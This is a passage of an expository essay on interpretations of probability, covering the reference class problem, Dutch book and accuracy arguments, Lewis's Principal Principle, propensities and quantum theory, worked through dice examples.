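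He also applies it to Jaynes, whose probabilities depend explicitly on information. In one of Jaynes's problems, one in six parts from each of ten good machines is defective, as is one in three from a bad machine. Each machine fills its own box. Somebody picks a box at random, takes out a part and finds it defective. The probability that the box came from the bad machine is then 1/6. If a robot repeated this many times, a sixth of the defective parts it drew would come from the bad machine's box. Vervoort thinks Jaynes's "information" is a description of the robot's experiment, and he conjectures that the same holds wherever Bayesian methods give usable results.

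This account explains several things well. Frequencies obey the axioms automatically, since the share of even throws is the sum of the shares of 2, 4 and 6. Strangers who follow the same protocol get the same numbers, and a neighbour who bets against the guest will win at a predictable rate. Vervoort also points out that the temperature of a gas depends on the distribution of speeds among its molecules, and everyone measures the same temperature, whatever they believe about the molecules. Anyone who simulates the friend who names a losing face has to program the friend's rule, and so will hardly overlook the detail that makes the Monty Hall problem confusing.

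### One throw in several series

However, the machine's three series overlap. If the die under the cup shows a six, that throw belongs to the series of all throws, the series of even throws and the series of throws that the camera marked. A guest who has to bet on it needs a single probability. Treating the series as different experiments gives each its own frequency but does not determine which frequency the guest should use.

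Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn discussed it in 1866. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek splits it in two. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability is when the event belongs to many classes. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once one accepts that every probability is conditional on something. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on, and he concedes it remains.

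Vervoort considers the whole problem solved because, in his view, a probability always belongs to a stated experiment. He thinks the probability that this particular die will show a six is only a way of speaking about a series of throws. That answers the metaphysical question, but the guest still has to decide how to bet.

The obvious choice is the narrowest class that one has reliable figures for, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Which class that is depends on each person's information. The friend can tell that the throw belongs to the sixes, and the neighbour can tell that it belongs to the even throws. The guest can place it only among all throws and so should say 1/6. Vervoort removed knowledge from the probabilities, but a person still needs it to choose an experiment.

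One of Vervoort's examples shows how closely the two descriptions match. A soft plastic cube lies on a drumhead, and a pin underneath tosses it whenever someone presses a button. The pin strikes 20,000 positions in a fixed order, and each position always produces the same face. Alice can't see the pin. After 10,000 tosses she has found no pattern, and each face has come up about a sixth of the time. Bob, the engineer, sees the pin's position and predicts every toss. Vervoort accepts that whether someone classifies the device as random depends on what they know. He considers this harmless because Alice and Bob are doing different experiments and would measure the same probabilities if they did the same one.

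Suppose Alice and Bob both bet on the next toss. They share the same button, pin and cube, and the only difference is that Bob has seen the pin's position and Alice has not. If Bob's display fails, he will go back to assigning a probability of 1/6, although the pin will strike the same spot. Vervoort includes the eye in the system that registers the result, so he can count the display as part of Bob's experiment. But then a full description of the experiment has to include what its observer has seen, which other writers call the observer's information.

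### Classes that overlap

The choice is harder when neither class contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the problem by such cases, in which one individual belongs to both classes and the event has a different frequency in each. Suppose an unknown die shows "two or six" in 2/3 of its even throws and in 1/3 of its throws of at least four. Someone learns that the present throw is both even and at least four, so it is a 4 or a 6. A fair die has these two frequencies, and for it the probability of "two or six" is now 1/2. For other dice with the same two frequencies, the probability can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

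Roth and Tolbert also discuss a legal puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians. Taken literally, though, these figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people unless he was counted in both groups. If a few more people had paid, the figures would not settle whether Alfred did, and the puzzle would remain.

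The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read probabilities for individual patients as credences, partly to avoid difficulties such as choosing a reference class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations should count for the patient, and that a doctor with a credence still has to make this decision.

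Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is smaller when people make many predictions. Suppose the guest and the neighbour each state a probability of a six for 600 throws. The guest always says 1/6, while the neighbour says 1/3 about 300 times and 0 otherwise. Both expect 100 sixes, and both will be about right. But on the 300 or so throws where the neighbour's probability is higher, the guest expects 50 sixes and about 100 will occur, an excess of nearly eight standard deviations. The throws on which two forecasters disagree form a reference class, and checking the results there shows that at least one of them is inaccurate. Two sets of forecasts that differ widely on a large share of cases therefore cannot both pass such checks. The problem remains for a single throw, which allows no such check.

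The record gives a guest who can see the neighbour's forecasts a reason to adopt them, but it does not make 1/6 a mistake for a guest who hears nothing.

### Where the dependence lies

For the die under the cup, Vervoort and a Bayesian such as Jaynes agree on every probability. The averaging rule holds for frequencies too, since the share of sixes among all throws is the average of the share among even results and the share among odd results, weighted by the number of throws of each kind. Jaynes would write P(six | I), where I is the information, and say that the neighbour has different information from the guest. Vervoort writes P(R | C), where R is the result and C the conditions, and would say that the neighbour's six is a result under different conditions. The two descriptions are interchangeable whenever the information amounts to a rule for sorting repeatable throws.

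The frequency view of probability better explains why a stranger can test the value 1/3. The information view is more helpful for seeing why three people at one table should bet differently on the same throw, and why hearing another person's probability can be a reason to change one's own. Aumann's theorem depends on what people know about each other's knowledge, which a frequentist could express only by sorting throws according to what each observer had seen and heard.

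The translation fails where nobody can describe a series. Vervoort's example is the probability that a dictator will start a world war. He allows a subjective "likelihood" for it but no probability in the scientific sense, because nobody can repeat the experiment. The two views also differ when two people with the same information state different probabilities for a six. According to Vervoort, enough throws under the stated conditions will show that at least one of them is wrong.

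## What the cases imply for subjective probability

Whether two people with the same information about a die can both be right to state different probabilities depends on what a probability is. Discussions of the question often run three claims together:

- The right probability depends on a person's information.
- A probability is somebody's degree of belief.
- The world contains no chances.

Every dice and coin case so far supports the claim about information. The guest, the neighbour and the friend should bet differently on the same throw, and so should two captains if only one has seen the coin's starting side. But the other two claims do not follow from the claim about information.

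Information can affect probabilities even if probabilities are not anybody's beliefs. Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap regarded a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis. On that view, "the die is fair and the throw is even" supports "six" to degree 1/3 even if nobody thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that current evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even when everyone is irrationally certain of it. Vervoort replaces belief differently, by treating information as a condition of the experiment.

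The dependence on information does not rule out objective chances either. Two people who see a table from different distances may estimate its length differently, but the table still has a length. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), counted himself a subjectivist but held that science needs both credence and chance. One of his examples is the chance that an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, will decay within a year.

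### Degrees of belief as prices

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. According to *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti had worked out his version by 1928 and published first.

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price in euros at which the person would be as willing to buy as to sell a ticket that pays one euro if the event occurs. The guest's price for a ticket on six is 16.7 cents.

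Nothing in this definition makes a person's prices obey the probability axioms. The argument that they should obey them is called the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at the person's own prices, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose somebody prices a ticket on five at 20 cents, a ticket on six at 20 cents, and a ticket on "at least five" at 30 cents, although the addition rule requires 40. A bookmaker sells this person the first two tickets and buys the third. The person's gains and losses in cents are:

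| Throw | Ticket on five | Ticket on six | Ticket on "at least five" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −20 | −20 | +30 | −10 |
| 5 | +80 | −20 | −70 | −10 |
| 6 | −20 | +80 | −70 | −10 |

If the price of "at least five" were above 40 cents, the bookmaker would make the opposite trades. A similar argument supports the requirement that the whole outcome space has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.51 each to a statement and its negation, and so would pay 1.02 dollars for two tickets that together pay exactly one dollar.

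The argument so far does not rule out that everyone is exposed to such losses, whatever their prices. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that people whose prices obey the axioms are safe from them. If the prices of bets on a die come from a probability measure, each bet has an expected gain of zero under that measure, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money on every face would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists. Prices that allow no sure loss are called coherent.

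All three measures in the running example are coherent, because none of them commits its holder to a certain loss. If the die is fair, someone who uses the loaded measure and pays 50 cents for a ticket worth one euro on a six loses 33 cents on average, but gains 50 cents when a six comes up. Someone who uses the degenerate measure would pay a full euro for the same ticket and could never gain anything, but would get the euro back on a six.

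*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits Lewis with a version of the Dutch book argument for bets at different times, which supports the rule that people should plan to change their probabilities by conditioning. Suppose the guest uses the uniform measure but plans to give a six probability 1/2 after hearing "even", instead of 1/3. Before the friend speaks, a bookmaker buys two tickets from the guest at the guest's prices. One pays a euro on a six and costs 16.7 cents, and the other pays 50 cents on an odd number and costs 25 cents. If the friend says "odd", the bookmaker collects 50 cents. If the friend says "even", the bookmaker sells the ticket on six back to the guest for 50 cents. Either way, the bookmaker has paid 41.7 cents and received 50.

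Bets are an imperfect way to measure belief. D'Agostini's *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum* points out that somebody may think an event 99.9999 per cent probable and still refuse to stake 999,999 dollars on it to win one dollar, if that is all the money they have. The prize can also lose its value when the event occurs, as it would have for a man in Britain who stood to win a million pounds by betting on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999.

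Ramsey derived subjective probabilities from preferences. Suppose a person would rather have a bicycle than an umbrella and doesn't care how a die lands, apart from the prize it brings. If the person is indifferent between "bicycle if even, umbrella if odd" and the reverse, then "even" has probability 1/2 for that person. Ramsey used events of this kind to measure how much the person values different things, and then used those values to find other probabilities. For example, suppose getting nothing has value 0, an umbrella 1 and a bicycle 6. If the person is indifferent between getting an umbrella for certain and getting a bicycle only if the die shows a six, then a six has probability 1/6 for that person.

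The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that uses accuracy instead of bets. Suppose somebody gives "six" a probability of 0.2 and "not six" 0.6. One can measure the error by counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and adding the squared differences between these values and the probabilities. The error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if the die shows a six and 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if it doesn't. With 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1, the errors are 0.98 and 0.18, so this pair is more accurate whatever the die shows. Joyce proved that, for a wide class of error measures, any probabilities that violate the axioms are less accurate in every case than some that satisfy them.

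### The charge of arbitrariness

Orthodox followers of de Finetti require only that people obey the probability axioms and change their probabilities by conditioning. De Finetti wrote that the reasons for a person's probability need not come from a precise criterion. In the preface to a 1974 book, quoted in the blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he declared that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. He accepted that people have probabilities but denied that these are features of the world.

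The slogan has lost the theory some support. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and the philosopher Maria Carla Galavotti, who regret that it gave subjectivism "a halo of arbitrariness". The same paper reports that the statistician R. A. Fisher thought Bayesian probabilities measured "merely psychological tendencies" and were useless for science.

D'Agostini complains that many people confuse "subjective" with "arbitrary". In the earlier article he replies that people cannot believe whatever they like. He can imagine a flying horse, for example, without believing in one. Offering a bet can also show that a stated probability is invented. Someone who claims to give an event a probability of 50 per cent should accept an even bet on either side, and if they will take only one side, 50 per cent was not their real opinion.

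This answers the suspicion that people make up their probabilities, but not the worry that they may sincerely hold strange opinions. A person may accept every measurement of the inspector's symmetrical die and still, sincerely and coherently, give a six a probability of 0.5. D'Agostini adds that rational people with the same information will agree, so that agreement between people takes the place of objectivity. This requires more than coherence, which allows people with the same information to disagree.

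An eccentric who sincerely holds the loaded measure for a fair die will have a logarithmic score about 0.24 lower per throw than someone who holds the uniform measure, or 24 lower over a hundred throws. If the eccentric gives some probability to the die being fair, conditioning on the results will also bring the probability of a six down towards 1/6. Marchildon (2021), in *On the relation between quantum theory and probability*, notes that evidence can bring two people's beliefs closer in this way, though for de Finetti this does not mean that they are approaching an objective probability.

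Ramsey thought coherence was the logic of partial belief, but he also asked what makes a belief reasonable. He considered habits of forming opinions, such as expecting yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He said the best degree of belief for someone with this habit is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this standard, the best probability of a six for someone who meets many ordinary dice is about 1/6, and assigning one half is a bad habit.

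### One body of evidence, several measures

Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that a probability describes a person's state of information, but thought that the same information should give everyone the same measure. The strongest form of this view is the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in any statement. Permissivists deny this. The philosopher Jon Williamson takes a position in between. He requires credences to match the evidence about frequencies and otherwise to divide probability as evenly as possible between the basic outcomes, but does not claim that these rules always leave only one answer.

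A family of measures for repeated throws shows where the two sides part. Suppose a person starts as if each face had already come up k times. After N throws with n₆ sixes, the probability of another six is

(n₆ + k) / (N + 6k).

The flat prior over measures corresponds to k = 1, and the customer of the reputable dice shop has k = 50.

| Record | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No throws | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
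| One throw, a six | 0.688 | 0.286 | 0.169 |
| 20 throws, four sixes | 0.199 | 0.192 | 0.169 |
| Wolf's 20,000 throws, 3,932 sixes | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.196 |

The probabilities in each column are the same for all six faces before any throw, obey the axioms and follow from conditioning. The reprinting argument gives 1/6 for the first throw whatever k is, but it does not determine k, which sets how quickly a person learns from the results. Permissivists can argue from this that several values of k are rational. Carnap first assumed that there was a single correct measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, but later allowed many.

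Defenders of uniqueness can reply that this makes the choice arbitrary. Suppose that, after one throw, the evidence supports 0.286 no better than 0.169. A person could then choose k by drawing lots, and the resulting belief about the die would be as rational as any other. But a belief chosen that way does not seem to be about the die at all. Permissivists answer that people do not regard their own probabilities as interchangeable with the alternatives. Someone whose probability is 0.286 expects the best logarithmic score from stating 0.286, and so has a reason not to switch to 0.169.

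Jaynes would look for a difference in information behind any difference in k. That explains the two dice shops, since the novelty shop is more likely to sell a heavily biased die. It is harder to apply to two people who know the same things about the same shop and still learn at different rates. One could also save uniqueness by holding that such evidence supports a whole set of measures, but sets of measures have their own difficulties. Uniqueness is convincing for the first throw of a symmetrical die, because any preference for a face needs a reason. Nobody has found an equally good argument for a unique k, though the choice hardly matters after a record as long as Wolf's.

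### Credence that follows chance

Lewis accepted that credences should be coherent and added a rule about chance, which he introduced with a questionnaire about a coin to be tossed at noon. A person who is sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent should believe in heads to degree 0.5. The degree should stay at 0.5 even if the coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, as long as the person is still sure of the 50 per cent, because earlier tosses bear on the next one only through what they show about the chance. But if it is now afternoon and a reliable witness reports that the coin fell heads, the degree should be close to 1.

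In the last question, the person is unsure of the chance of heads. They give a probability of 0.27 to a chance of 50 per cent, 0.22 to 35 per cent, and 0.51 to 80 per cent. Their credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62. The guest used the same kind of calculation when the favoured face was unknown.

Lewis called his rule the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x.

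Here C is any reasonable starting credence, X is the statement that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the result only through its chance. Past throws and the construction of the die are admissible, but a look under the cup is not. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads, and mentions that Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant.

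Someone who violates the rule does not face a certain loss on a single throw. A person who is sure that the chance of a six is 0.5 but pays 60 cents for the ticket loses 10 cents on average, and gains 40 cents if the six comes up. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* still gives an argument of the Dutch book type for the rule, along with similar arguments for the axioms and for conditioning.

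Lewis holds that chances change with time and that "what's past is no longer chancy." His example is a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at each fork, and hopes to reach the centre by noon. The chance of success may be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78 per cent at 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 per cent.

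For the die under the cup, the number on top therefore already has chance 1, and every other number has chance 0. If a six is on top, the chance of a six is now 1, but the guest's credence in a six is still rightly 1/6. The guest thinks the present chance is 1 with probability 1/6 and 0 with probability 5/6. So even someone who believes in chances also needs credences, including when the chance is already settled at 0 or 1.

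### Tendencies of an experiment

Popper located probability in the physical situation instead. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property like a person's habit, which appears in an endless series of throws. Popper attributed this tendency, or propensity, to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. Evidence from real objects favours Popper's version. How often Jaynes's pickle-jar lid landed heads depended on how he threw it, so no single tendency can belong to the lid alone.

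Propensity theories differ over what a propensity is a tendency to produce. In Popper's earlier view, throwing a fair die has a very strong tendency to produce threes in about a sixth of a long series, but this implies little about a single throw. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that throwing the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to produce a three each time. That leaves it unclear why the frequency in a long series should be near 1/6.

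Not every probability can be a propensity. Marchildon supposes that somebody picks at random between a fair die and a rigged one that shows a three a quarter of the time, and then throws a three. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the die was the rigged one is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 3/5. But the three has no tendency to have come from the rigged die, because the throw did not cause the choice of die. Most of the probabilities of hypotheses in the earlier cases, such as where the weight is or whether Wolf's die was too long, are not propensities either.

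Critics also call propensities empty. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and "the die shows a six one sixth of the time because it tends to" may explain no more. A commenter called cubefox, replying to the essay by Herrmann and colleagues, compared a propensity to the fragility of a vase, which nobody considers mysterious. The comparison helps, but the structure of the material explains the vase's fragility. The corresponding explanation for the die would include its shape, its bounces and the variation in how people throw it, and that variation is not a property of any single throw.

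D'Agostini combines propensities with degrees of belief. He accepts that a box with three white balls in five has a physical tendency of 3/5 to yield a white one, much as it has a mass. Someone sure of the tendency should adopt it as a degree of belief, and someone unsure should average over its possible values. In his talks, the probability of white is 1/2 for both the inspected box and the unknown box, but it comes from one known tendency for the first and from an average of six possible ones for the second. He learned of Lewis's paper only late in writing his own and found its opening pages "amazingly in tune" with his views.

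D'Agostini holds that a tendency can be defined without a long series of trials. Like a mass, it may change with time, and nobody can perform endless trials at one moment. A die's tendencies, for example, may change as its edges wear. He applies the same reasoning to the charged kaon, a particle that decays into a muon and a neutrino in about 64 per cent of cases. Somebody is as confident that a kaon will decay this way as that a ball drawn from a box will be white when 64 of its 100 balls are white.

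### Being wrong about a die

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni opened their 2025 essay with the thought that a fair die really has a one-sixth probability of landing on 2, even if everybody believed otherwise. Cubefox turned this into an objection to subjective probability. People say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high". If the probability is just the speaker's degree of belief, the sentence means that the belief was weak but actually strong, which is a contradiction.

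Suppose the guest learns about the weight and says, "I thought a six had probability 1/6, but it was really one half." For Lewis, the guest had no information about the chance, so 1/6 was the right degree of belief, but it would have been wrong to say that the chance was 1/6. Jaynes would say that 1/6 was correct given the earlier information and one half is correct given the new information. De Finetti can point out that the guest did not know that the die contains a weight, or that the weight will make sixes far more frequent in a long series. Neither of these facts is a probability, and being wrong about them is an ordinary error.

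Cubefox's other example is harder for de Finetti. Someone believes that a perfectly symmetrical coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Before any toss, this person may be right about the coin's physical properties, and de Finetti's theory gives no grounds for criticising the belief. Jaynes can object that the person's information does not distinguish the sides, and Lewis can object if the chance is 50 per cent and the person has evidence of it.

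The discussion beneath *Probability is in the Mind* contains the same protest. One commenter said that the gömböc, a convex solid that always rolls back to one resting position, has a 100 per cent chance of righting itself, whatever anyone knows. The example is convincing because the result doesn't depend on how the gömböc starts, whereas the result of a coin flip does depend on how the flip starts. The essay describes a machine whose coin flips land heads half the time, and a robot that watches the machine and predicts each flip with 90 per cent accuracy. It concludes that neither probability is the real one. Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating one's own ignorance as a property of the object.

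### Whether dice need chances

Herrmann and colleagues lean towards the view that chances are unreal, but they do not try to prove it. They argue that exchangeable beliefs can play the role of chance in reasoning, since by de Finetti's theorem a person who has them already reasons as if there were an unknown chance. On their account, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60 per cent chance of success has seen enough patients to expect about that rate, and need not suppose that the drug has an inherent success rate.

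A commenter called TAG replied that a use for probabilities in the mind is no evidence against probabilities in the world, because there could be both. TAG also questioned the appeal to simplicity, since whether chance or determinism looks like the extra assumption depends on which one you start from. Daniel Herrmann agreed that the theorem does not rule out chances and shows only that standard statistical reasoning can manage without them. TAG still objected that the essay's title, *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, claims more than that.

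TAG is right about the logic, but the essay's more modest claim is strong for an ordinary die, because mechanics and the spread of starting conditions already account for the frequencies. Adding a chance to these would not help the guest predict anything.

Whether such a chance could exist if the mechanism is deterministic is a separate question. Lewis thought that it could not, unless it was 0 or 1, and his own principle gives a reason. He counted every detail of the past as admissible evidence, however hard to discover. In a deterministic world, the exact motion of the die at release and the laws of nature together imply the result. Someone who knew both and also believed that the chance of a six was 1/6 would have to give a six a credence of 1/6 and also a credence of either 0 or 1.

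*David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) used Lewis's later account of laws to reach the opposite conclusion, that events can have chances even when each follows from its past. On that account, the laws of nature belong to the true description of the world that best combines simplicity with strength, which is how much the description covers. Descriptions that contain probabilities are also judged by fit, which is how probable they make what actually happened. A list of every throw ever made would be strong but far too long to be simple. Adding one probability distribution over starting conditions to the laws of mechanics makes the description slightly less simple but much stronger, as in the physics of gases. The resulting probabilities therefore count as chances.

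The philosopher Carl Hoefer extends this idea to everyday regularities such as the punctuality of trains, so dice would certainly qualify. To keep the Principal Principle, a defender of these chances has to treat exact knowledge of the starting conditions as inadmissible, like a look under the cup. A remaining difficulty is that actual results can mislead. If people had thrown only a few dice in all of history, and sixes had happened to be common, the best description might give six a chance that a believer in propensities would call too high. On Loewer's account it could not be too high, because the chance is whatever the best description gives.

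### Why quantum theory leaves the question open

If the world is not deterministic, the argument against chances loses its main premise. Radioactivity gave physicists their first strong reason to doubt determinism. A law gives the share of a sample that will decay in a given time, but nobody could explain why one atom decays today and another much later. Ernest Rutherford and Marie Curie thought that complicated processes inside the atom might determine when it decays, much as unknown details of a throw determine how a die lands.

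Quantum theory did not settle which picture is right, because several accounts of the world are compatible with its rule for probabilities. The rule, named after the physicist Max Born, gives the relative frequencies of results when someone prepares many systems in the same way and measures them. In one account, the theory with random collapses that Loewer describes, chance is part of the basic law. The wave function, which represents a system's state, follows a deterministic law except that at any moment it has a chance of collapsing into a narrower one.

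In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles follow a deterministic law, and the probabilities come from a distribution over their starting positions, as they do for the spinning pointer. With the right distribution, the theory yields the statistics of standard quantum mechanics, so we cannot tell from observed frequencies which of the two is true. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic. Every possible result occurs in some branch of the world, so its defenders have to explain what the probability of one result means. Herrmann notes that they usually do so by adding a principle of rational belief, which makes probability partly subjective again. Marchildon concludes that some interpretations of probability suit some interpretations of quantum theory particularly well, but that choosing an interpretation of one never requires a particular interpretation of the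 other.

A commenter called quiet_NaN sorted examples by where the uncertainty lies. With a card lying face down or a chaotic but deterministic system, it is only in the observer's mind, while with a quantum measurement it is in the world, unless one adds something to the theory. Herrmann replied that anyone who gives some probability to a theory with random collapses should not rule out basic chances. For the card and the chaotic system, he still thought de Finetti's theorem was strong evidence against treating chance as a thing. De Finetti himself would not have let physics decide the matter. According to Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, de Finetti rejected both determinism and indeterminism.

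Even if basic chances exist, they may have little effect on how a die lands. Lewis thought that a coin toss was a genuine chance process, because the air slows the coin partly through chemical bonds that form and break at random when air molecules hit it. But such effects may be tiny compared with the effect of the throw. A die released in one particular way might then have a 0.98 chance of showing a six, and one released slightly differently a 0.01 chance. The guest knows nothing about the release and so has to average over all these chances. If nothing favours one face over another, the average is 1/6, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the guest's ignorance of the throw.
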